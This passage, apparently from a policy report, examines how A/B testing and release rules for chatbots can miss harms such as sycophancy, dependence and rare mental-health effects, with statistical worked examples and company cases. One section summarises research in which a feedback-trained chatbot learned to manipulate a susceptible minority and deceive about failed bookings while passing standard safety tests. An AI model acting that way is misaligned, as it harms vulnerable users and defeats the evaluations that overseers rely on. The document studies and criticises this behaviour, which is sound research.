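An early test can also understate the new version, because people who are used to the old one need time to adjust. This is called a *primacy effect*. Kohavi and colleagues treat both effects as threats to *external validity*, meaning that a result may be correct for the test but fail to hold afterwards. Not all gains fade; in Chai's test of three reward models, the retention gains grew over 30 days.

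Novelty is a particular concern for the unprompted pictures in Meta's version 10, because a seven-day test can't show whether people still liked them a month later.

To check for novelty, a company can plot the lift by the number of days since each user first received the new version. A lift that shrinks steadily may be due to novelty. The plot must include people who have stopped using the chatbot, or the company will repeat the error of counting only those who stay. The company can also separately analyze people who joined during the test, since they weren't used to the old version. If long-standing users show a lift and newcomers don't, novelty is a likely explanation, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

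In their textbook on A/B testing, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) warn of *carryover effects*, in which people's experience in one test influences their behaviour in the next. If a company gives a second new variant to the group that just used the first, the second may get credit for habits that the first created. Reassigning users between tests, as Slingshot did, spreads these habits evenly across the new groups on average.

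### Changes that interact

A company may test two changes separately, find that both help, and release them together, assuming the gains will add up. Mudd and colleagues make this assumption when they total the effects of many experiments, and call it a reasonable approximation because most effects are small. The assumption is probably safe for a new button and a faster page, but riskier for a chatbot, where both changes can affect the tone of the same reply.

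Suppose one change adds a warm greeting and another adds a word of encouragement at the end. The company divides its users among all four combinations and measures next-day retention.

| | No encouragement | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| No greeting | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Greeting | 40.8% | 40.2% |

Each change alone adds 0.8 points, so the company would expect 41.6% with both. It gets 40.2%, perhaps because the two together seem cloying. The *interaction* is the actual result minus the expected one, here −1.4 points.

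Interactions are hard to detect. With 20,000 users split among the four groups, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.4 points, as large as the interaction itself. In an ordinary A/B test with the same number of users, the standard error of the difference between two versions is half that. A company therefore needs four times as many users to measure an interaction as precisely as a simple difference. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, in addition to larger combinations.

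To make a release decision, the company can merge all the changes and test the finished model directly against the current one, without measuring every interaction between changes. This gives an unbiased estimate of the total lift but doesn't show which change caused it. For example, the gain from Meta's version 10 reflects the combined effect of everything that changed in that version, not only the pictures.

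A test of the finished model can reveal an interaction between training changes only if it measures the behavior that the interaction affects. OpenAI's live test of the April 2025 update covered all the changes together, but it measured users' reactions, not sycophancy. A company that combines training changes therefore needs to check the finished chatbot's manner again, even if each change passed the same checks separately.

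## Harms that a short test of averages can miss

A company can measure the average effect on next-day retention perfectly in an A/B test and still approve a version that harms people. The test won't reveal a harm that nobody measured or one too rare to show up among the users tested. The average can also improve while a minority of users become worse off, and some harms take longer to develop than the test lasts.

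### How many users a rare harm requires

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would be unwell whichever chatbot they used, so the figures don't measure harm that ChatGPT causes. A company has to compare randomly assigned groups of users to find out whether a new variant increases these numbers.

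The size of those groups depends on the *power* the company wants, which is the chance that the test will detect a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, is:

users per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power.

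| Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| Share of users active on a given day rises from 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 |
| A harm affecting 0.15% of users rises by 20% | 287,000 |
| A harm affecting 0.07% of users rises by 20% | 616,000 |
| A harm affecting 0.07% of users doubles | 34,000 |

A test designed to detect the half-point rise in daily use would therefore also detect a doubling of the rarer harm, but probably not a 20% rise. With 157,000 users per group, the company would expect about 110 people with signs of psychosis or mania in the control group and 132 in the test group. The test would have only a 29% chance of finding that difference significant, so a guardrail that blocks a variant only when the harm rises significantly would let this one through about seven times in ten. At 800 million users, 112,000 more people would then show such signs in a given week.

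OpenAI has enough users for a larger test, but few other companies do. Two groups of 616,000 would be about 0.15% of its 800 million users. If the variant really were harmful, a test of that size would be expected to cause about 86 additional cases. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 2025) argues that people should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to join. That is a good reason to ask for consent, but it doesn't justify leaving the harm unmeasured, because an ordinary release test exposes people to the same variant.

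The calculations so far assume the company can identify every case correctly. In practice it would use a classifier, a program that flags conversations with worrying signs. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Because real cases are so rare, nearly two-thirds of the users it flags are flagged wrongly. A 20% rise in real cases then increases the number of flagged users by only 7%, and the A/B test needs about 2 million users per group instead of 616,000. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

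The classifier's error rate may also differ between variants. If people write more emotionally to a warmer chatbot, the rate of false alarms might rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. The number of flagged users would then go up by 13%, even though no more users were ill. A larger test can't correct this, so clinicians would have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from both groups, without knowing which variant each came from.

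### When most users gain and a few lose

Suppose a new variant treats 98% of users exactly as the old one did, but tells the other 2% whatever they want to hear. If the share of positive ratings in that 2% rises from 40% to 90%, the overall share rises by one percentage point. An A/B test would correctly record an improvement, since the other users' ratings would not change.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on ratings can produce such a model. The researchers started with a small chatbot model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

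In one scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some highly rated encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. A short description of each user hinted at which kind they were. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else sound advice. This strategy earns the most reward, because encouraging everybody would lose points with the other 98%.

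Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a scenario about booking travel, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all.

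All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed their feedback to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. Their result shows that a model can learn to treat a group differently even when it makes up only 2% of users, but it does not show how often this happens in commercial training.

Later studies of real users support two of the assumptions. The first is that a small group uses chatbots very differently from everyone else. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers for emotional content over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most kinds of content, most users rarely or never triggered the classifier, but the top tenth triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude ratings supports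 the second assumption, that some users favorably rate replies that may harm them. Neither study tested whether a model had learned to single out such users.

A company can look for uneven effects by analysing susceptible users separately. In a test with 157,000 people per group, a 2% minority has 3,140 members in each group, enough to detect a change of about 3.5 percentage points in a rate near 50%, but not the half-point change that the whole test can detect. The company has to define the minority before the test, because searching through dozens of subgroups afterwards produces false alarms.

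### Predicting long-term effects from short-term ones

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that online companies run most experiments for two weeks or less, although they care about results over quarters or years. To estimate those later results, they use a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that predicts a long-term outcome.

Suppose 60% of past users who were active in their second week were still using the chatbot six months later, compared with 10% of those who weren't. A new variant raises second-week activity from 40% to 42%. The predicted six-month retention is 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 10% = 30% for the current version, and 0.42 × 60% + 0.58 × 10% = 31% for the new one. The company can estimate this gain of one percentage point without waiting six months.

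*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this kind of estimate. The company must assign users to the variants at random. Once the company accounts for what it already knew about the users, the variant must affect the long-term outcome only in ways that the short-term measures capture. And the relationship between the short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in the new test as in the past data.

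The second condition, called *surrogacy*, is the hardest to satisfy. If the new variant is more flattering, people might enjoy it for two weeks and then tire of it. If only 56% of those active in the second week stayed for six months, actual retention would be 0.42 × 56% + 0.58 × 10% = 29.3%, a loss, although the surrogate predicted a gain. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that changes commonly affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate.

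A short-term metric used as a surrogate for a long-term outcome can improve while that outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service. A change might greatly increase viewing among loyal subscribers, who would have stayed anyway, while slightly reducing it among those close to cancelling. Average viewing then rises while retention falls.

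*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with results after 63 days. It reports that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that the 14-day predictions would have launched, 79% were also significantly positive after 63 days, and none was significantly negative. The predictions missed 35% of the changes that succeeded.

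The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were not significant. Even predictions unrelated to the results would have matched them at least 68% of the time. The 79% and 86.5% figures also imply that agreement can't have exceeded 92.5%. Still, there were no serious reversals, which is good evidence that short tests usually get the direction right. The specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted, from 15 online platforms and four universities, also thought reversals were rare.

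They named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

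Flattery seems closer to clickbait than to most of what Netflix tests, because it makes a reply more pleasant without making it more useful. If so, chatbot companies should expect more reversals than Netflix found, though nobody has published a comparable set of long chatbot experiments. The Netflix evidence also concerns how well early viewing predicts later viewing. A chatbot company might predict six-month retention just as accurately without learning whether its users had become lonelier.

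### How Google measured a slow effect

Google developed a method to study *ad blindness*, people's tendency to ignore advertisements after seeing too many poor ones. Suppose showing more advertisements immediately raises clicks by 10%, but people's willingness to click then falls by 12% over several months. A short test would record only the initial gain, although clicks would eventually be 3.2% lower than before (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

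A longer test alone doesn't solve the problem, because the immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the system, often by more than the slow effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the slow effect from the immediate one. One is a *post-period*, in which Google gives both groups the same system after about three months and compares their behaviour. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw before.

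The other method gives results while the experiment is running. One group sees the new system every day. Each day, the software also picks a fresh random group of people who normally see the old system and shows them the new one for that day only. Both groups see the same system that day, but only the first group has had time to adapt. Google tracked users by *cookies*, small files that identify a browser, so it called this a cookie-day experiment.

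Google found that people's willingness to click on advertisements moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main cause was the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked. Google used this to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, and it cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited both users and the business.

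A chatbot company could copy the post-period by giving one group a flattering variant and another a plain one for three months, then moving everyone to the same version. It could then compare how often the groups ask for reassurance or how they respond to being corrected. The cookie-day method would be harder to copy because many people would notice if a familiar chatbot changed its manner for a day, whereas few notice a different number of advertisements. Users' saved conversations would also still contain the old manner.

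Google also had a financial reason to act, because ad blindness eventually reduced its income. If a chatbot's manner slowly makes people dependent, the company's income may increase instead.

### What the wellbeing trials found

Usage logs don't record loneliness, so researchers have to ask people about it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did so in a four-week trial, reported by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished.

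People used the engaging voice most, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those in the text group. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less dependent. Because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, adjusting for time weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. Even so, the engaging voice had the most use without worse average results, which counts against the idea that a more engaging manner is always more harmful.

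The trial's most alarming finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to heavy use. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all was good or bad for people.

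Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied personality more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

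In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, so a company that relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold. Yet people in the relationship-seeking groups reported more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Asking people again after a month would partly correct the first impression, but measuring retention might not, because people can keep coming back to something they enjoy less.

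The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on average emotional or social health, and the estimate for emotional health makes an average change of more than about 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. But Kirk and colleagues identified some people who liked the chatbot less over time yet became sadder about parting from it, and called this a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional such person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The statistical evidence is modest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025, and the pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction.

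Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found a harm that users' ratings of a chatbot would not have shown. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Session after session, people rated the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. But its users were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). They didn't spend less time with other people, so a record of their social activity would not have shown the difference either. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

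The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, so researchers should try to reproduce it in another trial. Still, this is the clearest example of a variant that would probably win a preference test while leaving its users slightly worse off.

Some effects may be common to every variant, and an A/B test between variants cannot reveal them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The chatbot's manner may have had little to do with the effect, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. The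 result is also uncertain because 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and participants knew which group they were in.

Other results are less worrying or harder to interpret. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links continued companionship with AI to lower wellbeing, but its participants chose their own level of use, so other differences between them could explain the link.

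### Whether offline tests fill the gap

One reply is that A/B tests were never meant to catch such harms. Companies have offline safety tests for that, which don't require waiting for rare events. OpenAI gives this reason for testing its models on difficult conversations before release. If a model handles 92% of them acceptably and a new version handles only 88%, about 880 conversations per version are enough to detect the drop with 80% power. An A/B test would need hundreds of thousands of users to detect a modest rise in the harm itself.

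This argument is convincing for bad replies that experts can recognise. A preference test may miss these replies entirely. When OpenAI added a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over time, users in internal testing showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without it. A company that kept only features that users preferred would have had no reason to keep it.

A test protects users only if the company runs it before release. OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT when it developed new tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. The August 2025 version gave acceptable replies in 50% of the test conversations about emotional reliance and 27% of those about emergencies. The October update raised these figures to 97% and 92%. OpenAI said only then that it would add both subjects to its standard tests for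 future models. The August version behaved better in ordinary use than its scores suggest, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. But the scores still show that a model could pass the earlier checks with serious weaknesses.

Offline tests also have to resemble the conversations where the harm occurs. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained passed general tests because those tests lacked the cues that identified susceptible users. Long conversations are another weak point, and OpenAI has said it needs to improve its safeguards in them. Expert judgement has limits too, since clinicians in OpenAI's reviews agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

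A harder problem is that a slow harm may build up without a single bad reply. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot agreed with people about everyday matters such as habits and careers. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any one conversation, but three weeks of them left people a little less satisfied with their friends and families.

Companies could run their own trials to look for this kind of harm. With about 390 people per group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the one in social satisfaction. Groups of this size are enough because the effect is an average shift on a scale. A company planning a major change to its chatbot's personality could recruit 800 volunteers, assign them to the old or new version for three weeks, and ask about their relationships before and after. Psychosis is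 rare, so the trial would be far too small to detect a change in it, and the company would still need the offline tests.

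## Release rules inside companies

A sycophancy test or a wellbeing trial protects users only if someone can stop a release because of the result. In April 2025, OpenAI had no rule requiring it to act on its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. Companies can adopt several kinds of rules for how metrics affect release decisions, and most cost little compared with training a model.

### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

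A company can block a launch over a bad personality, as it would over a safety failure. In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block it. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI had launched the April update in almost exactly those circumstances, so the rule would have stopped it if OpenAI had already adopted and followed it.

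| Promise in May 2025 | Public evidence since |
|---|---|
| Block launches over behaviour, including personality | No known case of a launch blocked for this reason |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process | OpenAI listed sycophancy among its targeted assessments in March 2026 |
| Test models better against the Model Spec | OpenAI published Model Spec Evals in March 2026 |
| Give expert testers more weight | A spokeswoman cited expert review as a safeguard, but no known case shows testers overruling a metric |

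OpenAI has clearly done more measuring, but it is unknown whether it has blocked any launches, because companies rarely announce launches they cancel. It would also be hard for outsiders to tell if OpenAI broke its promise to "formally consider" behaviour, because it set no limit on sycophancy and didn't name who decides.

The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable than GPT-4o, but launched it with weaknesses in handling emotional reliance that its tests at the time didn't cover. Commercial pressure also grew. Platformer wrote in December 2025 that OpenAI had come to focus on ordinary business risks, including declining engagement, and that it released GPT-5.2 little more than a week after Altman's "code red". Staff would find it hardest to insist on a rule with no fixed threshold during a quick release, though the speed doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check.

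xAI's model cards show why a threshold matters. The company reported a sycophancy rate of 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4, and released the model anyway. A limit of 0.10 would have stopped it, or at least forced xAI to explain why the two figures weren't comparable. The test also has to stay the same from release to release, which xAI's did not.

### A veto for expert testers

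Under a qualitative veto, people who know the chatbot's intended personality well talk to each candidate version and can stop its release regardless of the metrics. OpenAI's promise falls short of this, because testers give their impressions but someone else weighs them. With a veto, the Model Behavior team could have stopped HH, the version OpenAI released in April 2025.

Testers can also notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions sometimes said goodbye to people who had just said hello. Few companies would have set a limit on farewells in advance, but anyone who chatted with the aggressively trained version for an afternoon could have spotted the problem.

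Testers are much less likely to find rare faults than common ones. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in one of every 1,000 conversations, a team that holds 300 ordinary conversations with it has a 74% chance of never seeing the fault. Testers' tastes may also differ from the public's, so a team that prefers dry prose could block a version that people rightly find kinder.

A temporary veto would reduce that risk. An objection would pause the release for a day or two while reviewers ran a blind comparison of the two versions' replies, which would make it easier to tell a real increase in flattery from a difference in taste.

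OpenAI also said it might sometimes offer an opt-in "alpha" version before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which an A/B test can't show. But people who sign up for unfinished software are unlikely to be typical users, so their approval shouldn't override the testers' objections.

### Guardrails with a stated margin

Many guardrails block a version only if it makes something significantly worse. This rewards small tests, since a company that collects little data will rarely find a significant difference. A stricter guardrail requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a stated margin. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority test*. With a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version that is worse by the full margin, the rule is:

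measured increase + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose the current version gives unearned praise in 8% of replies, and the company will accept an increase of less than 1 percentage point. It checks 2,000 replies from each version, all from different users. If the new version's true rate is 9%, it has about an 80% chance of passing a guardrail that blocks only significant increases, and about a 5% chance of passing the margin rule.

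The stricter rule also blocks good versions when data are scarce. A candidate exactly as good as the current version would pass about 32% of the time with 2,000 replies per version, and about 83% with 10,000. The company therefore has a reason to collect more data, whereas the usual rule gives it a reason to collect less.

Slingshot's sycophancy check on its chatbot Ash blocked a variant, though the difference in sycophancy was so large that almost any rule would have caught it. Meta requires new versions of its AI characters to pass automated safety evaluations and red teaming. Nie and colleagues' list of the most significant reply traits Meta monitored includes false refusals, preachiness and emoji, but not sycophancy or any measure of users' wellbeing.

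Small increases can also add up. Five releases that each raise unearned praise by 0.9 percentage points could take it from 8% to 12.5%, even if each increase is within the margin. The company therefore also needs a fixed baseline or an absolute limit.

### Limits on optimisation

Meta limits a new version's win rate over the previous one, as measured by its reward model. Nie and colleagues give two different figures for this limit. In their account of version 12, the failed release, they say that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. In their discussion of user signals, they put the limit at 70%.

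Version 12's win rate was 70.7%, so even the looser cap would have blocked it. But the margin would have been small, and Version 12 is the only known failure, so the same cap might not block the next one.

Either cap limits the change in each release but not the total change over many releases. If every version beats its predecessor 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds multiply to about 26 to 1 over eight releases, so the last version would beat the original 96% of the time. This calculation assumes that the reward model stays the same, but Meta retrains its own.

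The cap also guards against errors in the reward model. It gives little protection if the model correctly predicts that people like flattery, because each release can then achieve a modest win rate by flattering users slightly more than the last.

Another of Meta's controls is better suited to detecting changes in personality. Engineers compare chosen and rejected replies for superficial features, such as length, emoji or a phrase like "I feel like...", and check whether these features become more common after each stage of training. This comparison would probably have revealed the link between hearts and goodbyes in Meta's heart experiment, and engineers could have corrected the data before training on it.

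### Holdout groups and records of the losers

A *holdout* is a small random group of users who stay on an old version for months so that a company can measure the combined effect of many releases. Web companies have run comparable long experiments, such as Facebook's on quality controls. OpenAI's and Meta's published accounts of their release processes don't describe a holdout for chatbot personality.

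Nie and colleagues show that engagement with Meta's chatbots grew over nine months, but note that model updates don't account for all of the growth. Meta could have measured how much the updates contributed by keeping a group of users on the first public version.

A holdout would also let a company test whether a year of updates had left people better off. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations on a wellbeing survey, with 80% power, takes about 6,300 responses per group. If a fifth of people respond, the company must invite about 31,000 people from each group. For a chatbot with 10 million users, a 1% holdout would be large enough, since it would contain 100,000 people.

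This control would not have caught HH in time, since OpenAI withdrew it after four days. The control is better suited to gradual changes, such as the increase in flattery that Altman attributed to the last couple of GPT-4o updates. It also requires the company to keep running an old model for people in the holdout. Engineers would have to add urgent safety fixes to that model without changing its manner, which may be difficult.

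A less demanding rule is to keep a written record of each release decision. The record would list every variant tested, the metric chosen in advance, each variant's results and sycophancy score, the testers' objections, and who picked the winner and why. Among the published cases, Slingshot comes closest to this, as it reported results from eight cycles of tests on Ash. OpenAI has published much less about the candidates that lost to HH, and xAI reported sycophancy only for the version of Grok 4.1 that it released.

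Such a record wouldn't have stopped HH by itself, but it would have shown whether the testers raised concerns about sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on this point.

Over time, it would also let a company measure selection pressure directly. After 40 candidates, staff could calculate the correlation between sycophancy and the release metric. If the correlation were 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.63. That interval is wide but excludes zero, so the company would have evidence that its metric tends to favour flattery.

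### What developers write about engagement

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) illustrated its ban on other objectives with a user on the free plan who is short of money and wondering whether to upgrade. The approved reply is that the free plan may be enough. The examples of forbidden goals include revenue and upselling but not engagement or time spent. However, OpenAI states that the list is incomplete, and it later said that the commitment also covers some time spent.

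The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals more directly with the difference between pleasing people and helping them. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. One of the document's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that encouraged dependence to bring people back would violate that value, even if every reply were accurate.

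OpenAI's 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for covers the product as well as the model, so it is closer to a rule for the people who choose between versions. TMCnet's *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT's Goal* presented it as a choice of outcomes over engagement. That overstates the case, because the company also tracks return visits, the form of engagement on which HH reportedly did well.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is, and should not foster reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. The companies differ less on engagement than this contrast suggests, since both want a model that serves people's interests and not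 just their impulses.

None of this automatically binds the team that picks a variant. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the April update. OpenAI treats a conflict between training and the Spec as a serious bug, but says it may fix the conflict by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. It also says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product.

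A company would need a rule about its own decisions to bind its release team. For example, it could forbid staff to choose a version for its higher retention unless that version also did at least as well as the other versions on tests of sycophancy and user agency. An auditor could check from the release record whether staff had followed the rule, without having to guess why the model responded as it did.

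### Optimising for wellbeing

These controls all leave the main metric in place. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that every major provider should also offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Approval would remain a reasonable target for coding or summarising, where people can judge the result immediately.

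Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a harmless answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, but a rating of any single reply won't detect this. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that might:

- *Markers in individual replies*, such as whether the chatbot invites the user to consider another person's view or keeps sympathy separate from endorsement. These are the cheapest, but psychologists must first check that they predict real benefits.
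- *A model that predicts how a conversation will turn out* from its first part, so that training can reward good steps before the outcome is known.
- *Comparisons of whole conversations* by their later results, such as less regret. This is the most direct method and the most expensive, because somebody has to collect the results over time.

Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that wellbeing is hard to measure by pointing to established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which companies could ask volunteers to complete days or weeks later. They accept that answers will be sparse and possibly biased, and that follow-up could become intrusive.

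Differences in who answers a survey could seriously bias its results. Suppose 20% of users regret following a chatbot's advice. If 30% of them answer the survey, compared with 60% of everyone else, measured regret is only 11%. If a new version lowers the response rate among regretful users to 15%, measured regret falls to 6%, even though just as many users regret the advice. A company would therefore need to compare response rates between versions and follow up with a random sample of those who don't reply.

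Developers could also end up gaming the new metric. A chatbot rewarded for inviting perspective-taking might end every reply with "How do you think she sees it?", much as Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye". Using regret as a metric has a worse problem, because a chatbot can reduce regret by persuading people that they were right. Flattering replies had roughly that effect in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues want several separate targets, with firm limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. This would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

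They more cautiously suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after validation. This seems right, because a model has less opportunity to exploit a measure that developers keep out of training. Repeatedly choosing between versions by that measure would still create some selection pressure.

Another objection is that a company shouldn't decide what is good for its users. A person may want comfort after a bad day and know that it isn't advice. Anderson and colleagues answer that people should choose the mode, receive a brief reason whenever the chatbot pushes back, and be free to overrule it. A company that chooses versions by retention also shapes people's conversations without asking what they want. But a company that imposed a wellbeing target on everyone would claim much more authority over their lives than one that offered it as an option.

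OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec takes a middle position, in which the model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or time. It may warn a user that they could regret sending an angry email, for example, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual view as a decision they have already made. A company could apply the same idea to ratings by showing users a reply again a week later and asking whether they still approve of it. This respects users' own judgement more than an expert's wellbeing score does, though it can't reveal mistakes they never discover.

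### Letting users choose

If people want different things, a company can let them choose a personality instead of looking for the one that does best on average. Anderson and colleagues propose three roles: a *concierge* that carries out requests, a *collaborator* that thinks a problem through with the user, and a *coach* that challenges them. Companies would disclose what they optimise each role for and rerun the same tests after every major update.

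Some critics think such settings are enough and that companies don't need to change the training. Ash partly supports this view, since Slingshot changed the chatbot's manner considerably through its system prompt alone. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for immediate approval will keep undermining instructions to be candid. Both points can be true, so a company should test whether its coach mode still disagrees with people after a long conversation.

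Letting users choose a chatbot's style works best if warmth and honesty are separate settings. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows for this in ChatGPT by letting personalisation change guidelines such as tone, but not override higher-level principles. Someone who selects a friendly style should therefore get a kinder explanation of a mistake, not a false assurance that there was none.

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality achieves less when most of them keep the default. If 5% of users change the setting, the company still decides the personality for the other 95%, and it may well use an A/B test to decide. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and menu layout steer people even when a mode is optional, and they want auditors to examine these too. The people who most need a chatbot that challenges them may also be the least likely to choose one. When Ibrahim and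 colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, more than half chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

A company could ask new users to pick a style before their first conversation, showing a short sample of each in random order. It should ask again after a month, because first impressions are a poor guide. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot fell by almost two-thirds over four weeks.

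## Law, regulators and outside scrutiny

A company can drop its own release rules when they become inconvenient, and outsiders rarely learn which metric it based a launch decision on. Most of the public evidence comes from papers that companies chose to publish and from employees who spoke to reporters. Authorities can demand internal records, and they began doing so in 2025 and 2026.

### The states' subpoena

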